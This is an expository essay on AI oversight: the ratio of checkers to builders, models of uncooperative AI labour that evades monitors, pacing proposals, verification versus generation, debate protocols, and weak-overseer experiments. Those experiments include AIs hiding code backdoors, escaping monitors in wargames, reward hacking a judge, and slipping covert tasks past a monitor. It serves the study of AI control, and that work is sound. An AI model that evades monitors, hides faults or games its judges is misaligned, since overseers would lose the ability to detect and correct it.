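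If AI multiplies each builder's output by 10 and each checker's by 3, the condition becomes 3*Cv* ≥ 10*Bg*. With 50 builders per checker, *v* must then be at least about 167 times *g* (50 × 10/3). The hour available for each check shrinks to the equivalent of 18 minutes of unassisted work. If each check still takes an hour of unassisted work, the developer needs one checker for every 15 builders instead of every 50.

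A steady difference in growth rates has the same effect. If builders' output doubles every six months and checkers' output doubles every year, the break-even ratio of checkers to builders doubles every year. A developer that started with just enough checkers would need eight times as many per builder after three years.

A team with exactly the break-even number of checkers will tend to see its backlog grow, because work arrives unevenly and checkers can't recover the hours they spent idle in a quiet week. Rejected work also has to be checked again, so if a fifth of all items fail on each pass, the checkers' load rises by a quarter.

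Checkers can reduce the load by sampling. If they examine one item in ten, they need a tenth of the staff and can still estimate quite well how often a model cuts corners. But they would miss a single disastrous action nine times out of ten. Sampling is much more useful when a monitor that needs little compute can pick out the suspicious tenth, though safety then depends on what the monitor misses.

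### When falling behind feeds on itself

The break-even ratio rests on the assumption that the checkers' productivity doesn't depend on what they check. This assumption becomes doubtful once AI systems do much of the checking and also help to build their successors. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has published a model of this situation, mostly the work of David Johnston. The model divides the AI labour used to build new AI into cooperative and uncooperative pools. Uncooperative labour is work that a sufficiently thorough later audit would flag as misbehaviour, and that tends to pass the same habits on to later systems.

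Cooperative labour sometimes produces uncooperative systems by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Uncooperative systems also reproduce themselves, for instance by influencing how developers train the next generation. Monitors catch some misbehaviour from both sources, and developers fix part of it. Cooperative labour improves the monitors, but uncooperative labour finds ways to evade them, and AI systems become harder to observe as they grow larger and more complex.

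When the uncooperative share of labour rises, less labour goes into improving the monitors and more goes into evading them. The monitors then catch less, and the uncooperative share rises further.

Once human labour is a negligible part of the total, the equations imply that a small uncooperative pool can grow without leakage only if (1 − *f*)*k* > 1, where *f* is the fraction of misbehaviour that fixes cover and *k* is how well uncooperative systems reproduce compared with cooperative ones. EleutherAI puts *f* at about 28% today, so *k* would have to exceed about 1.4, but its central estimate of *k* is 1. Under these estimates, uncooperative behaviour cannot grow on its own, though leakage keeps adding to it.

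With leakage included, the uncooperative share starts at 5% and settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as high risk. If *f* stayed at 28%, the share would be only about 16%. The rest of the increase comes from the loss of oversight, as *f* falls to about 19%. Without self-reproduction, the share from leakage alone would level off near 5%.

In this model, the share stays below 10% if investment in monitoring, relative to AI development as a whole, is about three times as high, or if developers fix known problems about six times faster. Even if they fix them extremely fast, the share is still about 8%, because they cannot fix problems nobody has noticed.

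The threefold figure is sensitive to its assumptions. EleutherAI acknowledges that most of today's misbehaviour doesn't reproduce itself, but treats all of it as if it does because it expects that to change. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduced itself, the uncooperative share would end up at around 1.5%. Halving the leakage estimate would also bring the share below 10%. When EleutherAI repeatedly drew the uncertain parameters at random, the share stayed below 10% in 35% of runs.

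Tracking detected misbehaviour helps somewhat in predicting outcomes. Overall, 35% of the paths in the sample end well. The share is 60% among paths where monitors detect no more misbehaviour than today when AI labour comes to equal human labour, and 29% among paths where they detect more. But every good path in the sample has a bad counterpart with almost identical monitoring results, so a clean monitoring record cannot prove safety.

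### Proposals to slow capability work

If checkers can't work faster, the other way to meet the break-even condition is for builders to produce less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for slowing down without stopping. He thinks a pause is infeasible. He also thinks it is undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology's benefits are great. But he thinks development is now moving too fast to manage safely.

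An earlier essay proposed that companies host embedded evaluators with employee-like access, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of development, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The second essay outlines legislation, including requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing. It also calls for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without people in control, and for broader control of the pace of frontier development.

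Amodei concedes that a company that stays in the lead to set an example also speeds up the field. This resembles the security dilemma Jervis described, and it is a reason to prefer rules that bind every developer. Such rules would also tend to protect whoever is ahead when they take effect, so rivals may be wary when the head of a leading company proposes them.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed more specific limits. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), the proposal would require developers to devote minimum shares of their computing power to customers and to transparent safety research, would restrict which model they may use for research, and would cap monthly risk. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), illustrates how small monthly risks add up with the example of a 1% monthly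 hazard, which produces an 11% chance of catastrophe over a year.

A regulator can more easily see how much computing power a developer uses than what the developer uses it for. The AI Futures Project accepts that legitimate safety research can advance capability. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), another companion paper, also defines safety research broadly, to include work on making models pursue the intended goals, work on understanding their internals, and testing, so a developer could meet a minimum share for safety research without adding any testers.

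### Moving computing power into safety research

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one developer under a regulator. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human experts in every field, which lasts 18 months at full speed. The developer uses half of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers, and its total computing power doubles every six months.

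The danger is a permanent loss of human control. Some of it builds up each month that a model of a given ability is in use, and the rest comes with each increase in ability, however slowly the developer makes it. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge *S*, which multiplies all later danger by e^(−*S*). Half of the usual learning requires no dedicated computing power. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing power, so quadrupling the share doubles that half.

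Gan then asks what a regulator could achieve if customers gave up 11.5% of the value they would otherwise have received over the 18 months. Holding safety research at 14.8% of computing power, with the increase taken from customers, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the research early lowers it to 51%. Under that plan, safety research starts with more than a third of all computing power and is back to 5% by the time the models are halfway to their final level of ability. Early research helps more because the knowledge gained reduces more of the danger still to come, and customers lose less because the developer has less computing power at that stage.

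If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the same policy lowers it to 14%. This probability is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the danger accumulated over the whole period. The policy cuts *H* by just under half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second, so the second result is less of an independent confirmation than it seems.

Under this policy, capability research keeps its half of the computing power, and every new ability arrives on schedule. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers the probability of catastrophe by less than one further percentage point. Cuts matter more if customers are willing to give up six times as much. The best plan that leaves capability research alone then brings the probability to 30%, and the best plan that cuts it brings the probability to 21%, or lower if customers could not have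 used the computing power freed by ending capability research. Slowing capability research is also difficult. Halving its share of computing power delays the end of the period by only about four months, because the developer's total keeps growing.

These results suggest that safety work can make a large difference even when capability work outweighs it. At a constant 14.8%, capability research has more than three times as much computing power as safety research. Safety research still does well because, in this model, an insight about a weak system protects equally well against every stronger one. A checker who clears a queue, by contrast, has to start again when the next batch arrives.

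But nobody has measured most of these numbers. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the division of computing power at full speed is an assumption. Gan sets the productivity of safety research, which is especially important, so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The 40% is the AI Futures Project's judgement about a regime in which developers must present a structured argument that a system is safe, and Gan chose to model that regime as a 12-month pause. This setting implies that a month of ordinary safety research removes about 8% of all later danger.

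The main scenario also assumes that danger ends when AI surpasses the experts and that safety research doesn't speed up capability research. Gan relaxes both assumptions. If the danger continues, who should pay for the extra safety work changes little, but a regulator who doesn't know whether safety research also advances capability can end up almost six percentage points worse off than one who does. The model represents rival developers only through a rule that no ability may arrive more than 12 months late, a proxy for the time a competitor would need to catch up.

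### Whether a slowdown helps by itself

The two models differ on the effect of a slowdown. EleutherAI measures time in doublings of AI labour. Monitoring, evasion and complexity all grow with that labour, so a ten-year transition passes through the same shares of uncooperative AI labour as a one-year transition. In this model, slowing down reduces the danger only if developers use the extra time to do more monitoring for each unit of AI growth.

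In Gan's model, safety knowledge accumulates over time, so slower capability research gives it longer to build up before each new ability arrives. But people also live with each dangerous model for longer. Under the main assumptions, the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive, cutting capability research would increase the total danger unless the freed computing power went into safety.

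Both pictures are partly right. Hiring testers, studying incidents and building a difficult new test take months, and a slower pace would help with all of them. Automated monitoring may improve mainly as AI models improve, in which case a slower pace would delay it too. Researchers can use a formal model to work out which of these assumptions supports a slowdown and how strong that assumption has to be, but not which is true of frontier AI. Gan's 51% and EleutherAI's 25% follow from their assumptions, so they would be poor forecasts.

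Some of the missing numbers can be measured. EleutherAI proposes that developers preserve old models, along with records of the work they did, and keep running newer tests on them. Once better tests stop finding new misbehaviour in an old model, testers will have a reasonable estimate of how much there was and how much the original tests missed. In Anthropic's published results, newer audits tend to find more misbehaviour in the same models, although the AI models that score the audits have also changed. Retesting several generations of models this way would show whether the share of misbehaviour that tests catch at release is rising or falling.

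## Whether checking is easier than making

For some problems, checking an answer takes far less than a fiftieth of the time spent finding it, so a single checker could keep up with 50 builders. A sudoku with 30 numbers printed in it has 51 empty cells, and there are about 5 × 10^48 ways to fill them with digits, but checking a finished grid only requires reading its 27 rows, columns and boxes. Finding a prime factor of 8,051 by trying 2, 3, 5 and so on takes 23 attempts, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The difference grows quickly with size. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Checking a proposed pair of factors takes a split second, but finding them is practically impossible.

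A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without being given a proof. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the proof and work out the answer. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP lie outside P. If they are right, no method can solve every case of those problems in polynomial time, so solving them is harder than checking a proof.

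### Why many researchers expect checking to be cheap

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argues in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in most fields. Football spectators can tell who is winning, shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build, and employers can judge their staff's work without redoing it. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and Leike wants AI to do most of it while people concentrate on judging the results.

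Leike estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviewers spend about three hours each. Checking a paper therefore takes about 1% of the labour of writing it, and one reviewer could serve about 80 authors. Separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject a paper, but two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also does not show that either committee was right, since both can overlook the same error.

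Leike adds that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would be in trouble too, because whoever found a good solution couldn't convince anyone else. But people reading a colleague's argument usually assume the colleague isn't trying to fool them, and an AI system might be. Leike accepts that deliberately hidden flaws may be much harder to find, such as a backdoor that someone plants in a model by controlling only the randomness in its training. If code might also be too dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch could take less work than finding the flaw.

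Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, makes a broader claim in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022): in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Christiano was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubts that people could check AI's contributions to alignment research. Christiano appeals to practical experience and gives no figures.

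The claim that checking is easier than making is most convincing for flaws that somebody has already found. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike imagines a language model that writes a whole code base with subtle bugs. People are bad at finding such bugs, but they can much more easily tell whether a possible bug is real once a second model points it out.

The AI researcher Jason Wei offers a more selective account. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), lists five properties that make a task cheap to check and therefore easy to train AI on:

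- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking one solution takes seconds
- checkers can handle many solutions at once
- the result of the check closely tracks the solution's quality
- the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them

Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it. Other tasks are much harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. If Wei is right, AI improves fastest at tasks that are easy to check, and a requirement like "does not mislead its users", which lacks at least the first two properties, provides neither a good training signal nor a quick test. This fits Taylor's observation that checking works well in mathematics but lags in engineering, biotechnology and defence.

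Wei also points out that people can make checking easier by working in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and good test cases do much the same for a program, but someone has to produce them first. Cryptographers can reject a weak cipher quickly today because they spent decades learning which attacks to try. In AI oversight, testers may have to repeat this initial work whenever a new ability makes an old test useless.

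### Claims about every case

The examples so far concern a single item, such as a grid, a paper or a bug. Some safety requirements do too, such as keeping a particular action within the user's permissions. But before releasing a model, a developer often wants to know that no input will make it do some harmful thing. One counterexample disproves such a claim and is often easy to check, but no single example can prove it. Many questions of this form belong to a class called co-NP, in which every "no" has a quickly checkable proof. Most computer scientists believe that for some of these questions a "yes" has no such proof.

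Checking software in general is harder still. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this result to every property of what a program computes, provided some programs have the property and others don't.

The same reasoning applies to harmful actions. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it will ever delete the user's files. To find out whether a program *P* halts, we could write a program *Q* that runs *P* in isolation, where it can't touch the files, and then deletes them. *Q* deletes the files only if *P* halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

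Rice's theorem rules out a method that gives the right answer for every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs. It is easy to prove, for example, that a program with no loops or recursive calls always halts. A checker may also answer "don't know", and a developer can then reject any program it doesn't approve. Similarly, many websites let users write in a simple markup language instead of HTML, the language of web pages, because harmless HTML is hard to tell from harmful HTML.

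Restricting the design usually means giving something up. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicitly written software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best.

Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to a language model whose input and output are limited in length, because the number of possible prompts is finite and a tester could in principle try them all. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows 10^100 prompts of just 20 tokens. The theorem becomes more relevant once a model can write and run its own programs.

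### How many trials without a failure

Testers who can't try every case can try a sample. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, it passes *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is close to 3/*p* when *p* is small. Testers therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in ten thousand, and about 3 million for one in a million. If they allow for one failure, they need about 4.7/*p* trials, or 47,000 for one in ten thousand.

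If people spend ten minutes grading each trial, 30,000 trials take 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years, and three million take 250 working years. AI graders are much cheaper, but they make mistakes. If a grader misses 14% of failures at random, about the rate at which Claude Mythos 5.1 got covert tasks past its monitor, the number of trials required rises only to about 3.5/*p*. But if a grader always misses the same type of failure, running more trials won't reveal it.

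The number of trials needed depends on how much people will use the system, not on how many people built it. To be 95% confident that the next *N* uses will produce fewer than one failure on average, testers need 3*N* trials without a failure. For a billion requests, that is three billion trials. Such testing can support claims about mistakes that people can tolerate and correct, but it is a poor way to show that a catastrophe won't happen even once.

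Testers can get by with fewer trials if they know something about how the system works. Suppose it has two safeguards, and a harmful action must get past both. If each fails less than once in a thousand times and they fail independently, both will fail at once less than once in a million times. Testing each safeguard 3,000 times would then replace 3 million trials of the whole system, with a small loss of confidence. But, as with Lohn's barriers, the result depends on the safeguards failing independently, and the testers would need separate evidence of that.

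The 3/*p* rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If 30,000 trials consist of 300 prompts, each reworded 100 times, they may provide little more evidence than 300 trials, which can only show that the failure rate is below about 1%. People who want to misuse a model also don't pick prompts at random. If one prompt in 10,000 gets past the safeguards, someone who tries 10,000 has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it. A model that recognises tests may behave differently in them, and then even a very large sample measures only its behaviour under test.

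### Wentworth's objection and the replies

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the argument that checking is easier than making relies on unrepresentative problems. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth points out that NP consists, by definition, of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can only show that checking is easier than making for that kind of problem. Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that halts is trivial, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program halts.

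One commenter replied that this compares making an easy example with judging a difficult one. Anyone can make a pile of sand more than six inches tall by making it twelve inches tall, but checking that a pile of 6.0000001 inches is tall enough requires precise instruments. A customer who receives a pile that close to six inches can ask for a taller one, just as a customer who receives a baffling program can send it back.

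Wentworth answered that sending back doubtful cases doesn't help against an adversary, who will look for bad work that seems clearly good. Wentworth also argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error, and that if missing an error carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The commenter responded that under that penalty nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

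The commenter also asked for examples of security holes that are hard to confirm even after someone has pointed them out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples, so not having seen any is very weak evidence that they are rare. The commenter answered that people can search for them, for instance by looking for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to recognise. In software, anyone who claims to have found a security hole can demonstrate it by attacking the system. The commenter looked at some entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

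Another commenter raised a problem that the contest doesn't address. An AI system can keep pointing out flaws, and people can keep fixing them, without anyone learning that none are left. The evidence from bugs therefore supports delegation much better than certification. A manager can delegate work and accept that some of it will be bad, but certifying that a model will never do something requires an argument about the flaws nobody has found.

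Wentworth extended the objection to household goods in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). Most things in Wentworth's house, from the keyboard to the refrigerator, probably have defects that would have been worth paying to avoid, but buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. A desk that puts the screen at a slightly wrong angle seems fine in the shop but causes a sore neck months later. Wentworth expects alignment research delegated to AI to have similar unnoticed defects, because the people delegating it don't know which features to examine.

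Several readers objected that this shows only that checking is hard, whereas the original claim was that it is easier than making. Sitting in a chair to see whether it is comfortable is still much easier than building one. They are right for the purpose of counting checkers, since the break-even ratio depends on how much effort checking takes relative to making. Wentworth's answer concerns safety more directly. If even one property is both necessary for survival and hard to verify, being able to check all the others easily won't be enough.

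### What theorems about debate promise

If flaws are hard to find but easy to confirm, it would help to have machines find them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge. Each debater is trying to win, so it has a reason to expose the other's errors, and the judge has to decide only the last narrow point in dispute.

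One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. The other debater, Bob, asks for the count in each half. Alice has to lie about at least one half. She says four for 1–8, which is true, and three for 9–16, which is false. Bob picks 9–16 and asks again. Alice claims one prime in 9–12 and two in 13–16, then one in 13–14 and one in 15–16, and finally has to claim that 15 is prime. Apart from some addition, the judge needs to know only that 15 = 3 × 5. A debate about the number of primes up to a billion would take about 30 halvings, and the judge would still test only one number.

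Irving and colleagues prove that, in a debate with perfect play, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE. This class contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if they take exponentially long. A judge who checks a single AI system's answers can settle only questions in NP. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that a debate's judge needs to read only around 20 bits for an input of a million bits.

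Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments analogies, and say that experiments have to establish whether, in practice, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Later work by Beth Barnes found a serious weakness, obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many very hard ones, and the honest debater may know there is an error without being able to find it.

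*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids this by requiring one debater to write out the whole argument. The other debater points to a supposed mistake, and people judge only that step. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is. The honest debater needs only somewhat more computing power than it would take to do the work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

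The theorem assumes that there is a written argument people could check in full if they had the time, that the debaters predict human judgements accurately, and that small errors in those judgements don't change the conclusion much. The effect of judges who are simply wrong about some questions is still an open question.

A fixed number of judgements can still be very large. When human judgement varies, the number grows with the square of *K*, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in the judgements. With the constants in the published protocol, even *K* = 1 requires about 20 million judgements to settle one disputed step. Those constants were chosen to make the proof work, and a practical version might need far fewer judgements, but the theorem doesn't establish that it would.

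Writing out the whole argument is also a demanding requirement. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to breaking a claim into parts. Bob now assigns a probability to each part, and Alice has to show that one of the probabilities is wrong. If neither can find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, Bob wins and the argument fails. The protocol also rejects correct arguments whose conclusions depend on very small changes in the probabilities. An earlier version of the paper's main theorem contained an error, which three of its authors found and fixed.

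*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on the guarantee of the 2025 protocol, which protects against dishonest arguments only on average and in which Bob's best strategy can depend on Alice's. In the new protocol, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. The paper's example is a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 examples are false. Bob has about a one-in-four chance of picking a false one at random, and eleven picks will catch the lie more than 95% of the time. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single false example would overturn it, and Bob would have to check them all. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to false examples.

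When Alice has to break each paper's claim down in turn, the number of debates needed multiplies with each level. With a one-in-four chance at each level, five levels take on the order of 4^5, or about 1,000, debates, while the full tree has 9.5 billion final claims. Ten levels take about a million debates. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it only asks people for judgements and uses no knowledge of how they reach them.

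Debate appeals to a developer with few checkers because it takes far less human time than reading everything. It still takes a lot of computing power, because the opponent has to be roughly as capable as the system it examines and may do a similar amount of work. The theorems are about whether an answer is correct, which is only part of safety. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that a debater can be honest and follow the rules but still reveal information it shouldn't.

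The cost of checking grows very differently for different safety claims:

| Claim | How the cost of checking grows | What the check depends on |
|---|---|---|
| This reported flaw is real | Usually little, even for a large system | Someone has found the flaw |
| This formal proof is valid | Roughly with the length of the proof | The statement captures the requirement |
| This long piece of work is correct (debate with a full written argument) | Human judgements stay fixed as the work gets longer; computing power grows slightly faster than the work | An equally capable opponent and reliable judges |
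| This long piece of work is correct (debate by breaking claims into parts) | By a constant factor for each level, four in the example above | An argument that small errors don't overturn |
| The system fails less often than *p* | 3/*p* trials without a failure | Independent trials that resemble real use |
| This particular program never does X | With the program's size and design, sometimes very steeply | An exact definition of X and a design that allows proof |
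| No prompt of up to *L* tokens causes X (trying them all) | About 100,000-fold for each extra token | A reliable test for X |
| Any program whatever can be sorted into "does X" and "never does X" | No general method exists | – |

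## Experiments with weak overseers and stronger systems

The theorems about debate assume players who argue perfectly, so they don't show how much a real overseer would catch. Experiments try to measure this by having a weaker model, or a person without the relevant expertise, supervise a more capable system. How well the overseer does depends heavily on the task and on the gap in ability. Only a few experiments address how much extra hours of checking help, which matters for deciding how many checkers to hire.

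### Oversight as a game between unequal players

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game in which a Guard tries to keep control and a Houdini, usually the more capable player, tries to get past it. Up to 14 language models played both roles against each other in four games, and Engels and colleagues converted the win rates into Elo ratings.

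Under the Elo rating system, which comes from chess, a Guard rated *G* beats a Houdini rated *H* with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)). If their ratings are equal, each wins half the time. If the Houdini is 200 points ahead, the Guard wins 24% of games. The Guard's share falls to 9% at 400 points and about 1% at 800.

Each model has one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini in each game. It also has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A 400-point gap in this general rating means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 10 times out of 11. The odds in an oversight game may be quite different, because general ability can matter more in one game than in another.

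Engels and colleagues link a model's general ability rating to its rating in a particular game with a curve made of three straight pieces. Below some level of general ability *g*₁, a model can't really play, and its game rating stays flat. Between *g*₁ and a higher level *g*₂, the game rating rises by α points for each point of general ability. Above *g*₂ it is flat again, because perfect play can't be improved on, as in noughts and crosses. If α is 0.5, a gain of 400 general points is worth 200 points in the game, which multiplies the odds of winning by about three instead of ten. Engels and colleagues first tested the curve on a simple counting game with a known winning strategy, and the three phases appeared, with some scatter among the weaker models.

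In Mafia, a party game, five villagers act as Guards and try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a working program, and the Guard judges whether someone has tampered with it. More capable Houdinis did better mainly because more of their faults worked. Their working faults were no harder to spot than those of less capable Houdinis.

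Wargames is a story about a fictional company close to building human-level AI. The company's AI tries to escape over five simulated months, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates events and decides who won. The narrator included a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma, apparently a character from a chatbot website, in 12% of the transcripts.

In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and the Guard, acting as judge, picks a winner. More capable judges did better on a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, while more capable debaters gained nothing. However, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the questions were equally hard throughout. The better judges may simply have known more of the answers. If so, the trend would not extend to questions that no judge could answer alone.

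| Game | What happens as models become more capable | Guard's success at a gap of 400 general points | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% | About even |
| Mafia | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% | 6.4 to 1 against |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% | 9 to 1 against |
| Wargames | Monitors improve, escaping AIs don't | 9.4% | 9.6 to 1 against |

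Debate is less of an exception than it seems, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, while a random player in the other games would almost never win.

### Supervising in steps

The success rates in the table already account for nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and supervises the next. With *n* steps, the gap between each Guard and the Houdini it faces is only 1/*n* of the total gap. But every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

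Suppose that ratings in a game rise point for point with general ability, and that the game gives a Guard a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini. If the Houdini is 800 points more capable, a Guard that faces it directly is 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time. With two steps of 400 points, the Guard has a 50% chance of winning each step and a 25% chance of winning both. With four steps, the chance of winning each rises to 76%, and the overall chance rises to 33%. With eight, the overall chance falls to 27% because there are more steps that can fail.

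If the game gives the Guard no advantage over an equal, extra steps lower the chance that oversight succeeds. With a 400-point gap, that chance is 9% in one step and about 6% in two. A developer who hopes to have each generation of models supervise the next therefore needs a form of oversight in which the overseer has an advantage over an equally capable system.

In all four games, the estimated success rate generally falls as the gap grows, and in Debate it settles near 50%. Engels and colleagues also give a formula for how risk accumulates over repeated rounds of oversight. If each new generation needs another round, each round has a 10% chance of failing, and any failure is permanent, then the chance of still being in control falls below half at the seventh round.

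The 400-point results are hard to treat as forecasts because they come from extending the fitted lines beyond the tested range. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis did not clearly win more than half their games against the weakest Guards, so a 90% failure rate is far from what happened in the trials.

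The Houdinis were also instructed to misbehave, and a model that had learned to deceive during training might act differently. Writing a good escape story is much easier than escaping, and people would have found many of the hidden faults obvious. But the Guards had few of the advantages that a real developer has over its own model.

### AI judges with help from a critic

In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues had weak language models judge stronger ones across a wide range of tasks. Recchia and colleagues report that debate had no consistent overall advantage in this study over open consultancy, in which one model argues for whichever answer it prefers. Debate did help the judges when that model argued for the wrong answer.

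Later experiments give a better idea of when a critic helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a model answer programming problems and abstract puzzles. A critic then agreed or disagreed with each answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and made no difference in the other two.

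In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could check for both conditions before relying on a critic.

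Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds of argument, the judges did just as well, so the extra computing power used for those rounds had not helped.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found a case where another round did help. They trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its answers. Without a critic, the model learned to win the judge's approval with wrong answers, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When they trained a critic alongside it, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed close to the peak. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed a little under half of the gap.

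They then weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length. With a single critique, the weakened judge was much less reliable than the normal one. Letting the model reply to the critique brought the weakened judge's accuracy close to what the normal judge had achieved with one critique. The reply had added nothing with the normal judge, so in this experiment more effort helped only by making up for some of the ability the weakened judge lacked.

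Debate also had drawbacks. Training took longer, and Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words because in early trials without a limit it won almost every time, whether or not the answer was correct. They could tell that the judge was failing because mathematics, unlike most fields, has an answer key.

More capable models are not always better overseers. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine language models acted as monitors, looking for a signal that a 20-line program could detect perfectly. They averaged 60.9%, not far above chance. The more capable models did no better, although a sample of nine could only have revealed a large effect. Once told what to compare, the same models made the comparison almost perfectly, though part of the shortfall remained unexplained. Much of the work in a case like this is deciding what to look for, and a larger model or more monitoring time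 may not help with that.

### People as overseers

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who consulted a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suspect this was partly because people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That approach improves on the model alone only as long as people know things the model doesn't.

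In one study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They could question an AI model that they knew was usually, but not always, right. Participants' accuracy started at about 55% and rose to 71% after they talked to the model for several minutes, but they would have reached 75% by accepting all of its answers. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall, but it did help when the model was wrong.

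The second study gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers received 48 questions with answers from GPT-4, which were again right 75% of the time, and spent roughly 20 minutes researching each one online. The half who also had AI-written suggestions about what to look up scored 73%, and the other half scored 74%. Accepting every answer without checking it would have scored at least as well. At 20 minutes per question, the checking would have taken about 1,700 hours in total.

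The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. A participant who confirmed one true claim in a wrong answer may then have trusted the rest of it. Offering later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't remove the effect.

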